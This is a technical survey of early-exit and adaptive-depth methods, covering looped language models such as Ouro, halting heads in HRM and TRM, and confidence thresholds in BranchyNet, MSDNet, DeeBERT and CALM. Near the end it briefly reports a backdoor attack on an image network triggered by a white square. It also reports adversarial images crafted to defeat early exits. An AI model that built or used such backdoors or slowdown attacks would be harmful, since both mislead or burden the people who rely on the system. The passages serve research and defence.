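Popescu and colleagues also tested simple exit rules on the released Ouro models, using six multiple-choice benchmarks for each model. They compared the gate with the best of several simple rules, setting every threshold on separate questions. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, by at most 0.3 points, and used fewer loops in seven. It was better on both counts in three. The gate was at least as accurate with fewer loops in another three, and in the remaining six one method was more accurate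 and the other used fewer loops. The gate's largest advantage in accuracy was 1.8 points, but it used more than one extra loop to achieve it.

I'd call that a draw, though the numbers come from single runs. The gate did much worse on the arithmetic task.

The comparison also does not test the larger claim at this scale, because nobody has trained a model like Ouro with fixed loss weights to see whether its trajectory would improve.

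### Stopping when the state stops changing

Some of the simple rules that did well on Ouro test for convergence rather than confidence. They compare the token's state or predicted probabilities with those from the previous loop and exit once the difference is small. Geiping and colleagues use this kind of exit, which needs no gate or extra training, in Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that repeats a block of four layers, 32 times on average in training. Zhu and colleagues found that stopping Ouro when its state changed by less than a set amount came within one or two points of their stage II gate on MMLU at two to three loops. On the arithmetic task, the results depended on what the rule compared. In one network with fixed loss weights, comparing predicted probabilities gave 99.9 percent accuracy at 2.3 loops, but comparing states used 5.8 of the six loops, and the checks made the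 network slower than it was without early exit.

A convergence rule approximates the marginal-value rule without forecasting, by using the size of the last change to estimate the value of the next one. It can stop on a token the model will never predict well, provided the prediction settles. But it can't stop before the second loop, it treats a change for the worse like an improvement, and it will stop during a plateau before a late gain, as a program that looks only one step ahead does.

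### The same exit for almost every token

Ouro's gate might match simple rules because they all distinguish hard tokens from easy ones equally well, or because the gate hardly distinguishes them. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra and colleagues counted where tokens exit across their benchmarks. Nearly all tokens exited at loop 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and almost none at loop 1. With $q$ at 0.3, essentially all prompt tokens and about 80 percent of generated tokens in the Thinking models exited at loop 2. Most tokens exited at the same loop as the previous token, and jumps of two or more loops almost never happened.

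Mishra and colleagues blame the entropy term. Stage I applies it to every token separately, which spreads out each token's exit probabilities, whether the token is a comma or the result of a calculation. If the probabilities are perfectly even, their running totals are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for every token. Any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5 then makes every token exit at loop 2, and any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.75 makes every token exit at loop 3, so the threshold determines the exit instead of the gate. Stage II drops the entropy term, but its targets all lie between 0.44 and 1, so it can't train the gate to assign a very high probability to exiting either.

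They fix this by applying the prior to the average of the exit probabilities over a training batch. Suppose each of four tokens exits at a different loop with certainty. Under the original loss, each token's exit distribution has zero entropy and misses a bonus of $\beta \ln 4$, which is 0.14 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Under the new loss there is no penalty, because the average exit probabilities of the four tokens are spread evenly over the loops.

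The change also brings in a price. Differentiating the new loss shows that token $i$ does best to exit at the loop $d$ with the lowest value of

$$L_{i,d} + \beta \ln\frac{\bar p_d}{g_d},$$

where $\bar p_d$ is the share of the batch that exits at loop $d$ and $g_d$ is the share that the prior assigns to it. A crowded loop carries a surcharge and an underused one a discount. With a uniform prior and $\beta$ at 0.1, if 70 percent of tokens exit at loop 4 and 10 percent at loop 2, a token should go on from loop 2 to loop 4 only if that lowers its loss by more than about 0.19. This is a marginal-value comparison in which the other tokens set the price. If too few tokens went deep, the price would turn negative and the loss would pay tokens to continue.

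Mishra and colleagues tested the change by training models with 160 million weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens of text, using three priors. Under the original loss, most tokens exited at loop 3 or 4, and at one point in training nearly all of them switched from one to the other at the same time. Under the new loss, each token's exit probabilities concentrated on one loop, a fair number of tokens exited at loops 1 and 2, and large differences in exit loop between neighbouring tokens became common. Models trained with either loss averaged about three loops. In the few samples the team inspected, the tokens that exited early were easy ones such as commas and spaces.

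Graves's network instead took more steps at commas. The training objectives may explain the difference, since adaptive computation time rewards the halting unit when extra updates improve later predictions. Ouro's gate and the gates in these small models learn only from the prediction for their own token, and training runs every token through all the loops whatever the gate outputs. Training therefore doesn't teach these gates to use extra loops on one token to improve predictions for later ones.

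Some routers make tokens compete for further loops. *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) describes tokens in Mixture-of-Depths and Mixture-of-Recursions as exiting in groups of fixed size. Suppose half of eight tokens may continue, and their gains from another loop would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. An ideal router continues with the first four, as it would if it required a minimum gain anywhere between 0.05 and 0.1. In a passage where no token would gain more than 0.01, half of them still continue. The designer fixes how much computation the group gets, which makes the hardware load predictable, but the gain a token needs to continue then depends on the other tokens in its group.

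### Savings that the cache cancelled

For a while, Ouro's early exits did not save any computation. A transformer's attention layers read numbers called keys and values, which are computed for earlier tokens and stored in a cache, and Ouro keeps a separate set for each loop. If a token exits at loop 2, the cache has no loop 3 keys and values from that token for later tokens to read. According to Mishra and colleagues, Ouro's code avoids this problem by running every token through all four loops and then using the prediction from the loop that the gate chose.

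Zhu and colleagues found that the 1.4-billion model could keep only the last loop's set while generating text with almost no loss on school mathematics problems (78.9 percent either way), but keeping only the first loop's set cut accuracy to 18.7 percent. Keeping only the last set saves memory but still requires every token to run the last loop, and Mishra and colleagues found that it reduces the score to zero on some benchmarks. Their own method lets a later token read the deepest set that each earlier token computed. It worked on the released models without retraining and cut computation and memory by up to 30 percent at about the same accuracy. They think retraining was unnecessary because Ouro's tokens nearly all exit at similar depths, so the missing sets seldom matter. Their small models with varied exits performed worse at first. Alternating ordinary training steps with steps that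 used the incomplete cache fixed this, and those models then predicted text better with early exits than with all four loops.

Batching is another obstacle. Graphics processors are efficient when they handle many requests at once, and standard software runs the same operations on every token in a batch. Schwethelm and colleagues wrote a scheduler that replaces finished tokens with new ones between loops. At the thresholds they selected, Ouro generated text 1.32 to 1.53 times as fast as with four loops for every token, which was 96 to 99 percent of the speedup they calculated to be possible. Better scheduling can't add much more, because the remaining limit is how often the model can exit early without losing accuracy.

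### Against a fixed number of loops

A working cache makes it possible to compare adaptive and fixed depth fairly. The table uses the average scores Mishra and colleagues report on benchmarks where the model writes out its answer. The last column gives the expected score if questions were randomly split between the next lower and next higher fixed number of loops, in proportions that match the adaptive model's average number of loops.

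| Model | Average loops | Adaptive exits | Random mix of fixed depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 2.63 | 58.0% | 51.4% |
| Ouro 1.4B | 3.21 | 62.4% | 61.3% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 2.30 | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 2.60 | 60.6% | 56.6% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 3.00 | 62.0% | 61.8% |

Adaptive exits are ahead by four to seven points between two and three loops, and by about a point or less from three loops on. On benchmarks where the model only scores given answers, the smaller model averaged 67.7 percent with the higher exit threshold and 67.8 percent with a fixed three loops.

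The gains at low depth could come from varying the depth within an answer, rather than from the gate's choice of tokens. The random mix varies depth only between questions, so it doesn't test this. Two loops are too few for long reasoning, and sending one token in five through a third loop might repair many answers no matter which tokens those are. Sending the same share of tokens deeper at random would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right ones.

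In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal states, on a version of Ouro. Giving more loops to the questions that the probe marked as hard did not improve the answers. The lack of improvement may have more to do with the extra loops than with the choice of questions, since Ouro's accuracy usually falls when it runs past the four loops it was trained with.

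## Halting heads trained to predict whether the answer is right

In the second stage of Ouro's training, the exit gate learned from how much each loop had lowered the loss. Other networks learn when to stop by predicting whether their current answer is right. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network, HRM, which has 27 million weights and learned to solve hard Sudokus and mazes from about 1,000 examples of each. It has two recurrent modules, one of which updates its state several times for each update of the other. After a fixed number of these updates, called a segment, the network gives a complete answer, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid. It then carries its state into the next segment and revises the answer.

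During training, Wang and colleagues update the network's parameters after every segment, using the loss on that segment's answer. The loss gets full weight at every segment a run reaches, whereas PonderNet and the first stage of Ouro's training give it little weight at steps where the network rarely halts.

### A value for halting and a value for continuing

HRM's halting unit, usually called a halting head, has two outputs. After segment $m$ it reads the state of the slower module and estimates the value of halting, $\hat Q_h^m$, and the value of continuing, $\hat Q_c^m$, both between 0 and 1. Training pushes them towards these targets:

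$$G_h^m = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad G_c^m = \max\big(\hat Q_h^{m+1},\, \hat Q_c^{m+1}\big).$$

The whole answer has to be right, so a Sudoku grid with 80 of its 81 cells correct has a halting target of 0. The target for continuing is the larger of the halting and continuing values one segment later, except at the maximum number of segments, where it is the next halting value. This is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. The reward is 1 for halting on a right answer and 0 for continuing.

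The network halts when the halting value exceeds the continuing value, or when it reaches the maximum number of segments. If the head learned to halt early, few training runs would reach later segments, leaving little data for estimating their values. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues sometimes force longer runs. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, they draw the minimum number of segments uniformly from the integers between 2 and the maximum, inclusive. Otherwise the minimum is 1. With a maximum of 16, the forced minimum averages 9.

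### When another segment is free

Unlike Hansen and Zilberstein's stopping rule for anytime algorithms, HRM's training puts no price on computation.

Suppose the head's values were exact. Continuing is worth at least as much as running one more segment and then halting, so

$$Q_c^m \ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q_h^{m+1}\big].$$

If a network never changes a right answer to a wrong one, its next answer is at least as likely to be right as its current one, so halting is never better than continuing.

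The table shows four puzzles with a maximum of three segments. The calculations assume that the network's state gives no information beyond the chances listed. The values for continuing include no penalty for extra segments, and the last column shows what would change with a penalty of 0.02 for each one.

| Puzzle | Chance of a right answer after segments 1, 2, 3 | Value of continuing after segments 1, 2 | Stops, no charge | Stops, charge 0.02 |
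|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0.60, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90 | 3 | 2 |
| Small late gain | 0.60, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.91 | 3 | 2 |
| Gets worse | 0.60, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| Hopeless | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

On the first puzzle, halting and continuing are both worth 0.90 after the second segment. The rule requires halting to be worth more, so the network runs the third segment without any benefit. On the hopeless puzzle, both values stay at zero and the network runs the maximum number of segments. It stops early only on the third puzzle.

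Wang and colleagues write that minimizing their loss leads to nearly optimal stopping decisions. That may be true for accuracy, but when there is no penalty for using more segments, running the maximum number on a solved puzzle is as good as stopping.

In a trained network, estimation errors break the ties, probably not at random. On a solved puzzle, the target for halting is exactly 1, while the target for continuing is one of the network's own estimates, which the squeezing function keeps slightly below 1, so halting is favoured. On a puzzle the network will never solve, the halting target is exactly 0 and the continuing target is slightly above it, so continuing is favoured. When the head is unsure, taking the larger of two noisy estimates inflates the value of continuing. For example, if both true values are 0.90 and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low, the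 larger one averages 0.925. Together these errors would make the network halt when it is nearly certain of its answer and otherwise keep going, as if it had an aspiration level close to 1. Nobody seems to have checked whether this is why trained HRMs halt.

### Keeping only the chance of being right

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in *Less is More* (2025), replaces HRM's two modules with a single smaller network and no longer predicts the value of continuing. HRM's target for that value depends on the next segment's values, so HRM has to run the network a second time at every training step, as Es'kin and Smorkalov explain in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026). TRM's head learns only the probability that the current answer is right. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) describes an inference procedure in which TRM stops once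 this probability exceeds 0.5, or after 16 segments, and gives its latest answer. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) contrasts this with Graves's averaged outputs and ponder cost.

TRM's rule is close to a pure aspiration-level rule. Training provides the estimate of quality, and the designer sets the level at 0.5. On the first three puzzles in the table, the rule stops after one segment because the chance of a right answer is 0.60, which is above 0.5. A second segment would raise that chance to 0.90, so a marginal-value rule would stop after the first only if the penalty for another segment were more than 0.30. On the hopeless puzzle, TRM's rule runs for the maximum number of segments.

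The simpler head doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. *Less is More* reports that TRM solved 87.4 percent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a very hard set compiled by Wang and colleagues, with the simpler head and 86.1 percent with HRM's two-valued head. That difference is no larger than chance would produce. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, trained TRM three times and averaged 83.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. HRM itself solved 55.0 percent in *Less is More*. Baek, Jo and colleagues also tried both stopping rules on their own model, which adds randomness to this kind of network. Halting when the predicted chance of being right exceeded 0.5 worked about as well as comparing two values, and their released code uses the 0.5 threshold.

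A correct answer may never reach a fixed halting threshold. Baek and colleagues test their models on N-Queens, where the network must add queens to a partly filled chessboard so that no queen attacks another. A starting position often has several solutions, but the training target counts an answer as right only if it matches the recorded one. Suppose a position has two solutions, each recorded half the time. No answer can then match with a probability above 0.5, so a well-calibrated head that needs a higher probability to halt would never do so, even when the network has found a valid solution.

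The head may also overestimate the chance that the network's answer to a new puzzle is right, which would make the network stop too early. This is because the head is trained on puzzles that the network has seen many times in altered forms and presumably solves far more often than new ones.

### Switching the halting head on

Wang and colleagues tested halting on Sudoku with a version of HRM trained on 3.8 million puzzles. As they raised the maximum number of segments, the average number used stayed low and nearly constant, while accuracy remained comparable to that of a model that always used the maximum.

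In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) found that the evaluation in the released code almost always ignores the halting head and runs every puzzle for the maximum number of steps. This keeps the puzzles in a batch synchronized, but leaves some doubt about whether the published accuracies are those of a network that stops on its own.

Ge and colleagues turned halting on and tested two stopping rules. One stopped the network when the halting value passed a threshold, and the other when the halting value exceeded the continuing value by a set margin. They varied the threshold and the margin, and concluded that halting doesn't improve results and that running the maximum number of segments works best. They also found Sudokus that the network solved in only two to four segments.

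Ge and colleagues' conclusion concerns accuracy, which halting isn't meant to raise. If right answers mostly stay right, running to the maximum should score best, because every extra segment is another chance to solve a puzzle. The relevant comparison is between halting and a fixed number of segments equal to halting's average, which Fojo and colleagues made for Graves's method. Ge and colleagues plot results for fixed numbers of segments and for the halting rules, but they don't match them for average computation.

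ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, examined HRM in 2025. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32 percent on hidden tasks from the first version of the benchmark, compared with the 41 percent claimed for public ones. Replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points, but allowing two repeated segments instead of one raised it by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it.

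Most of that benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but allowed only one at inference scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and run with one. Adding segments at inference made less difference. Using the halting head in training reduced the number of segments per task, and accuracy was up to a few points higher than with a fixed 16. At inference, ARC Prize followed the original code and ran every task for the maximum number of segments, and it listed the effect of halting there as an open question.

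### Running past the trained maximum

On Sudoku, accuracy keeps improving with segments well beyond the number used in training. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with at most 8 segments became more accurate when allowed 16. Baek and colleagues found that TRM, with halting disabled, solved 83.6 percent of Sudokus after 16 segments and 92.1 percent after 320, which cut the failures by about half. On ARC-AGI, Wang and colleagues saw minimal gains from extra segments, which they attributed to the small number of transformations in most solutions.

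A good halting head would greatly reduce the computation in these long runs. Suppose TRM stopped as soon as it had solved a puzzle and otherwise ran for the full 320 segments. The puzzles it solves within 16 segments would need at most 16 each, and the remaining 16.4 percent would need at most 320. The average would be at most 66 segments, about a fifth of the full amount, for the same accuracy. An aspiration level suits Sudoku well because a right answer can't be improved. The wasted computation would come from the 7.9 percent of puzzles that TRM fails to solve even after 320 segments, which would account for 25 of the 66 segments.

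To avoid that waste, the network would have to recognize puzzles it won't solve. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) tracked the internal state of the released HRM as it ran all 16 segments on 200 Sudokus, of which it solved 93. On the solved puzzles the state settled, with the average size of its changes falling from about 3.0 to 0.09. On the failed ones it kept oscillating. A head could use this difference to tell solved puzzles from unsolved ones, and so could a simple rule that stops when the state stops changing. Neither would identify the puzzles that the network will never solve, since one that it will solve at segment 200 may look just as unsettled at segment 16.

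A halting head is much less useful on mazes. Rodrigues and Kang found that 24.7 percent of HRM's answers contained a valid path after the first segment and 88.7 percent after the second. The share then levelled off near 93 percent. Stopping after two or three segments on every maze would save most of the computation without a halting head.

Rodrigues and Kang also trained probes to predict from the network's state whether its answers were correct. For individual Sudoku cells, a probe on the slower module was right 82.5 percent of the time, but always guessing "correct" would do about as well, because HRM fills about 82 percent of cells correctly. For whole mazes, the probe predicted whether the answer matched the solution exactly, and was right 77.5 percent of the time. HRM's halting head is also a linear readout of the slower module's state, so it may have the same difficulty on new puzzles,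 although Rodrigues and Kang didn't test the head itself.

Adding a small penalty for continuing would encourage HRM to halt on puzzles it is unlikely to solve. Subtracting 0.01 from each continuing target, for example, would break the tie on solved puzzles in favour of halting. It would also favour halting on unsolved puzzles when the chance of a later solution is too small to offset the penalty for the extra segments. A Sudoku with contradictory clues would be a simple test. TRM's rule should run to the maximum on it, while a head trained with the penalty should learn to stop early, provided that its training included puzzles the network couldn't solve.

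## Early exit at a confidence threshold

The Tiny Recursive Model stops when a trained head's estimate of the chance that the answer is right exceeds 0.5. A classification network doesn't need such a head because it already outputs a probability for each possible answer, and the highest can serve as its confidence, an estimate of the chance that it is right. For early exit, a designer attaches small classifiers to some of the intermediate layers and trains each one to predict the right answer from its layer's output. At inference, the network returns the answer from the first classifier whose confidence exceeds a threshold, or from the last layer if none does.

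The designer sets the threshold after training and can change it at any time.

### Measuring confidence

Let $y_c$ be the probability that a classifier gives to class $c$. Three common signals use only the current classifier's output:

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_c y_c \ln y_c, \qquad \text{top probability} = \max_c y_c, \qquad \text{margin} = y_{(1)} - y_{(2)},$$

where $y_{(1)}$ and $y_{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities. Low entropy means high confidence. A fourth signal compares layers. It counts how many times in a row a classifier has picked the same class as the one before it:

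$$m_i = \begin{cases} m_{i-1}+1 & \text{if classifiers } i \text{ and } i-1 \text{ pick the same class}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table follows an invented picture of a dog through a network with five classifiers.

| Classifier | Cat, dog, fox | Entropy | Top probability | Margin | Agreements in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.55, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
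| 3 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.06, 0.92, 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 3 |

The network stops at the third classifier if the rule requires a margin of 0.4, at the fourth if it requires a top probability of 0.9 or two agreements in a row, and at the fifth if it requires an entropy below 0.2.

The signals can also rank two outputs differently. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 have a lower entropy than 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 (0.69 against 1.00) but also a smaller margin (0.10 against 0.325). The first output is therefore more confident by entropy but less confident by margin.

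### Four early-exit networks

Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added one or two side branches to existing image classifiers and let an image exit early if the entropy of a branch's prediction was below a threshold. (The paper's entropy formula is missing its minus sign and, taken literally, would make every image exit at the first branch.) On handwritten digits, 94 percent of images left a small network at its first branch, and the average time per image on a CPU fell from 3.37 to 0.62 milliseconds with no loss of accuracy.

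Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, found that adding a single intermediate classifier to a standard image network could lower its final accuracy by up to 7 percent, probably because it pushed the early layers towards features that helped that classifier but not the later layers. Their network, MSDNet, gives later layers direct access to everything computed earlier. It exits when the highest class probability reaches a threshold. MSDNet classified about 75 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, some 6 points more than a standard network with the same average computation. Both the exits and the new architecture contributed to this gain.

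*DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models whose smaller versions have twelve layers. The researchers trained the full model, froze it, and then trained the intermediate classifiers, so the last layer's answers did not change. When deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, RoBERTa ran in 39 percent less time with no measurable loss of quality.

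The layer-by-layer results also show an advantage of thresholds over a rule that looks one step ahead. RoBERTa's accuracy stays flat over several early layers and then rises quickly. A one-step rule would stop on the flat stretch. Under the entropy threshold, very few inputs exited there because most predictions were still too uncertain, and the rest continued to the layers that improved accuracy.

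*BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced PABEE, which uses the agreement signal. With ALBERT, requiring six agreements in a row raised the average score on eight language tasks from 84.4 to 85.1 and made inference 1.57 times as fast. Six agreements can't happen before the seventh of ALBERT's twelve layers, so the speedup could hardly have exceeded 1.7. PABEE is a convergence rule, like the ones that did well on Ouro, and it sets no standard for the answer itself.

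### Where the number comes from

The other three systems look like plain aspiration-level rules in which a person sets the level, but hardly anyone based that level on how good an answer needs to be. Zhou and colleagues picked six agreements partly to keep the speedup comparable with that of other methods. Teerapittayanon and colleagues ran their networks with many combinations of thresholds, plotted accuracy against running time, and chose the thresholds at the point where the curve bends. Xin and colleagues used a similar curve to choose thresholds separately for each task.

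The resulting thresholds are hard to interpret as a single standard for a good enough answer. In one of the BranchyNet networks, the entropy had to fall below 0.0001 at the first branch but only below 0.05 at the second, a 500-fold difference. A trade-off between accuracy and computation could produce such a gap, because how much the remaining layers would improve the prediction and how much computation they require both change from exit to exit.

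MSDNet's thresholds come from a computing budget for a whole batch of images. The designer first measures $C_k$, the computation needed to reach classifier $k$, and assumes that an image leaves each classifier it reaches with the same probability $q$. The share of images leaving at classifier $k$ is then

$$q_k = z\,(1-q)^{k-1} q,$$

where $z$ makes the shares add up to 1. Next the designer finds the $q$ at which the average computation, $\sum_k q_k C_k$, fits the budget per image. Suppose three classifiers need 1, 2 and 4 units. With $q = 0.5$ the shares are 57, 29 and 14 percent, and the average is 1.71 units. If that is the budget, the first threshold is whatever top probability 57 percent of a set of validation images exceed at the first classifier, and the second follows in the same way.

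### The price behind a budget

A threshold that comes from a budget stands in for a price. To get the fewest errors out of a fixed amount of computation, the designer should spend each unit where it prevents the most errors. Let $g_k(p)$ be the average drop in the chance of error when an image with confidence $p$ at classifier $k$ continues to the next one. If $g_k$ falls as confidence rises, the best threshold $\theta_k$ satisfies

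$$g_k(\theta_k) = \mu\,(C_{k+1} - C_k),$$

with the same $\mu$ at every exit. This $\mu$ is the price of one unit of computation, and it is as high as it needs to be for the batch to stay within its budget.

Suppose a network has two classifiers, the first needing 1 unit of computation and the second 2 more. Confidence at the first is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and equals the chance of being right, and continuing to the second halves the chance of error. With an average budget of 2 units per image, half the images can continue, so the threshold is 0.75. For an image at the threshold, continuing cuts the chance of error from 0.25 to 0.125, a reduction of 0.0625 per extra unit. If the budget falls to 1.5 units, only a quarter of the images can continue, so the threshold falls to 0.625 and the reduction per extra unit at the threshold rises to about 0.094.

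Suppose a harder batch arrives, with confidence spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, and the budget is again 2 units. The best threshold for this batch is 0.55, but MSDNet fixes its thresholds in advance on validation images. With the stored value of 0.75, 90 percent of the harder images continue and the average rises to 2.8 units. The designer applied a marginal-value rule once, when solving for the budget, and the network then uses the resulting threshold in an aspiration-level rule.

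The match with a single trade-off between computation and errors is also only approximate. Assuming the same $q$ at every exit ignores differences in how much each block of layers improves the answers, so a unit of computation may prevent more errors at one exit than at another. Confidence also predicts the gain from continuing only on average. For example, when no layer can classify an image, confidence is low but running more layers doesn't help.

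### CALM and its guarantee on the whole output

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, a language model produces a long series of tokens, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) introduced CALM, a method that applies early exit token by token while controlling the quality of the whole text. They tested it mainly on a version of T5 with eight decoder layers. T5 is a transformer whose encoder reads the prompt and whose decoder writes the output.

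After each decoder layer $i$, CALM computes a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches the threshold $\lambda$, CALM emits the most likely token; otherwise it runs the next layer. Schuster and colleagues tried three confidence measures. The first is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. The second is the similarity between the hidden states after layers $i-1$ and $i$, which tests whether the state has converged. The third is the output of a small classifier, trained on the frozen model, that predicts whether the current top token matches the last layer's.

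This third signal estimates whether the remaining layers would change the chosen token, not how good that token is. It can therefore let the model exit early on an unpredictable word once the best guess has settled, even if the margin stays small through all eight layers.

When a token exits early, CALM fills the gaps in the cache by copying the token's last hidden state to the skipped layers, each of which computes its own keys and values from the copy. To test this, Schuster and colleagues let every token exit at the first layer whose top prediction matched the last layer's. A real system would have to run all the layers to find that exit point, but the test isolates the effect of copying. Summaries of news articles scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, using an average of 1.53 layers per token. The full model scored 38.32. Copying the exit layer's keys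 and values instead of its hidden state lowered the score to 23.02.

Mistakes early in a text do more harm than late ones, since more tokens follow them. CALM can therefore start with a strict threshold and relax it as the text gets longer, following

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1, where $t$ is the token's position, $N$ the maximum length and $\tau$ the speed of the relaxation.

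The user specifies how far the text may drift. Let $D$ be a measure of the difference between two texts, scaled from 0 to 1. CALM chooses $\lambda$ so that

$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[D(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{full}})\big] \le \delta\Big) \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $Y_{\text{early}}$ and $Y_{\text{full}}$ are the texts with and without early exit, $\delta$ is the user's tolerance and $\epsilon$ was 0.05 in the experiments. If reference texts are available, the user can instead limit how much early exit increases the error against the references.

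To find $\lambda$, CALM runs both versions of the model on $n$ calibration prompts and tests thresholds in descending order. For each it computes the average difference $\hat E$ and a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of so small an average if the true one exceeded $\delta$. A simple version is

$$p = e^{-2n\,(\delta - \hat E)^2}$$

when $\hat E$ is below $\delta$, and 1 otherwise. (Schuster and colleagues use a tighter bound.) With 1,000 prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, suppose thresholds of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 give average differences of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. The first three have p-values below 0.01, while the fourth has one of 0.17. The search stops there and CALM uses 0.85, although 0.80 also met the tolerance on the calibration prompts.

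The guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so a particular summary may be much worse than $\delta$. It holds only for new prompts of the same kind as the calibration prompts. In its first form, it also ensures only that the output resembles the full model's, including its mistakes.

The table gives the average number of decoder layers per token, out of eight, and the estimated speedup of the whole model when CALM uses the margin.

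| Requirement | Summaries | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from full output at most 0.1 | 5.7 layers, 1.4× | 3.4 layers, 2.0× | 1.7 layers, 1.6× |
| Difference from full output at most 0.25 | 2.6 layers, 2.6× | 1.8 layers, 2.8× | 1.0 layers, 1.9× |
| Added error at most 0.02 | 3.8 layers, 2.0× | 3.2 layers, 2.1× | 1.7 layers, 1.6× |
| Added error at most 0.05 | 1.7 layers, 3.5× | 2.0 layers, 2.7× | 1.7 layers, 1.6× |

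Computing the margin requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary after every layer. For summaries with a tolerance of 0.25, this roughly doubled the decoder's arithmetic, even though two thirds of the layers didn't run. The model still generated text faster, because the next layer can start while the hardware computes the margin. The trained classifier used more layers, 4.5 on average, but reduced the arithmetic by a factor of 1.15 and doubled the speed.

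### Confident too soon, or right too soon

A threshold of 0.9 is a reliable guide to accuracy only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning it is right about 90 percent of the time when its top probability is 0.9. Intermediate classifiers often aren't calibrated. On a paraphrase recognition task, Zhou and colleagues found that the entropy of ALBERT's predictions kept falling through its last layers, while its error rate rose after the tenth. On such a model, a stricter threshold can send inputs on to layers whose predictions are more confident but more often wrong.

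MSDNet sets its thresholds so that a certain share of images passes each one, and CALM sets its threshold by measuring the finished texts, so neither MSDNet's budget nor CALM's guarantee depends on calibrated probabilities. A miscalibrated signal makes both methods less efficient, but the budget and the guarantee still hold as long as new inputs resemble the ones used to set the thresholds.

Later layers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, call this the destructive effect of overthinking. They attached six classifiers to VGG-16, an image network, without changing its original weights. The original network classified 59 percent of pictures from 200 classes correctly. On 75 percent of the pictures, at least one of the seven classifiers (the six added ones and the original) was right, so an ideal exit rule would have raised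 accuracy by 16 points. Across their networks and tasks, an earlier classifier had given the right answer in up to half of all errors.

Some of the right answers that later layers overturned must be luck, since a network that switches between a few plausible labels will often hit the correct one on the way. A confidence threshold recovers few of these answers. On the same network, early exit raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points. The overturned right answers had an average top probability of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other right answers, so they rarely passed the threshold.

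Early exit worked far better against a backdoor attack. Kaya and colleagues tested a network that an attacker had trained to label any picture with a small white square as a dog. The square mostly didn't affect the early classifiers, but the last layers changed the prediction to dog. Exiting once the top class probability reached 0.8 raised accuracy on those pictures from 12 to 84 percent.

### Inputs that never reach the threshold

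An aspiration-level rule should waste the most computation on inputs it can't satisfy. Kaya and colleagues calculated that VGG-16's average computation would fall by 43 percent if every picture left at the first classifier that got it right. But 29 percent of the pictures would still go through the whole network, including the 25 percent that no classifier gets right, which would take up nearly half of the remaining computation. If those pictures left at the first classifier instead, the total would drop from 57 to about 35 percent of the full amount, with the same accuracy. So even a rule that always recognized a right answer would waste a good deal of computation, and avoiding that waste requires predicting whether more layers will help.

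An attacker can deliberately create inputs that prevent early exits. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) made imperceptible changes to images, designed to make every intermediate classifier spread its probability evenly over the classes. They scored how well a network uses its exits from 0, when every image runs through all the layers, to almost 1, when most images exit very early. The attack reduced this score by 90 to 100 percent. When a small device ran the first layers and sent undecided images to a remote server, the attack made responses take 1.5 to 5 times as long.

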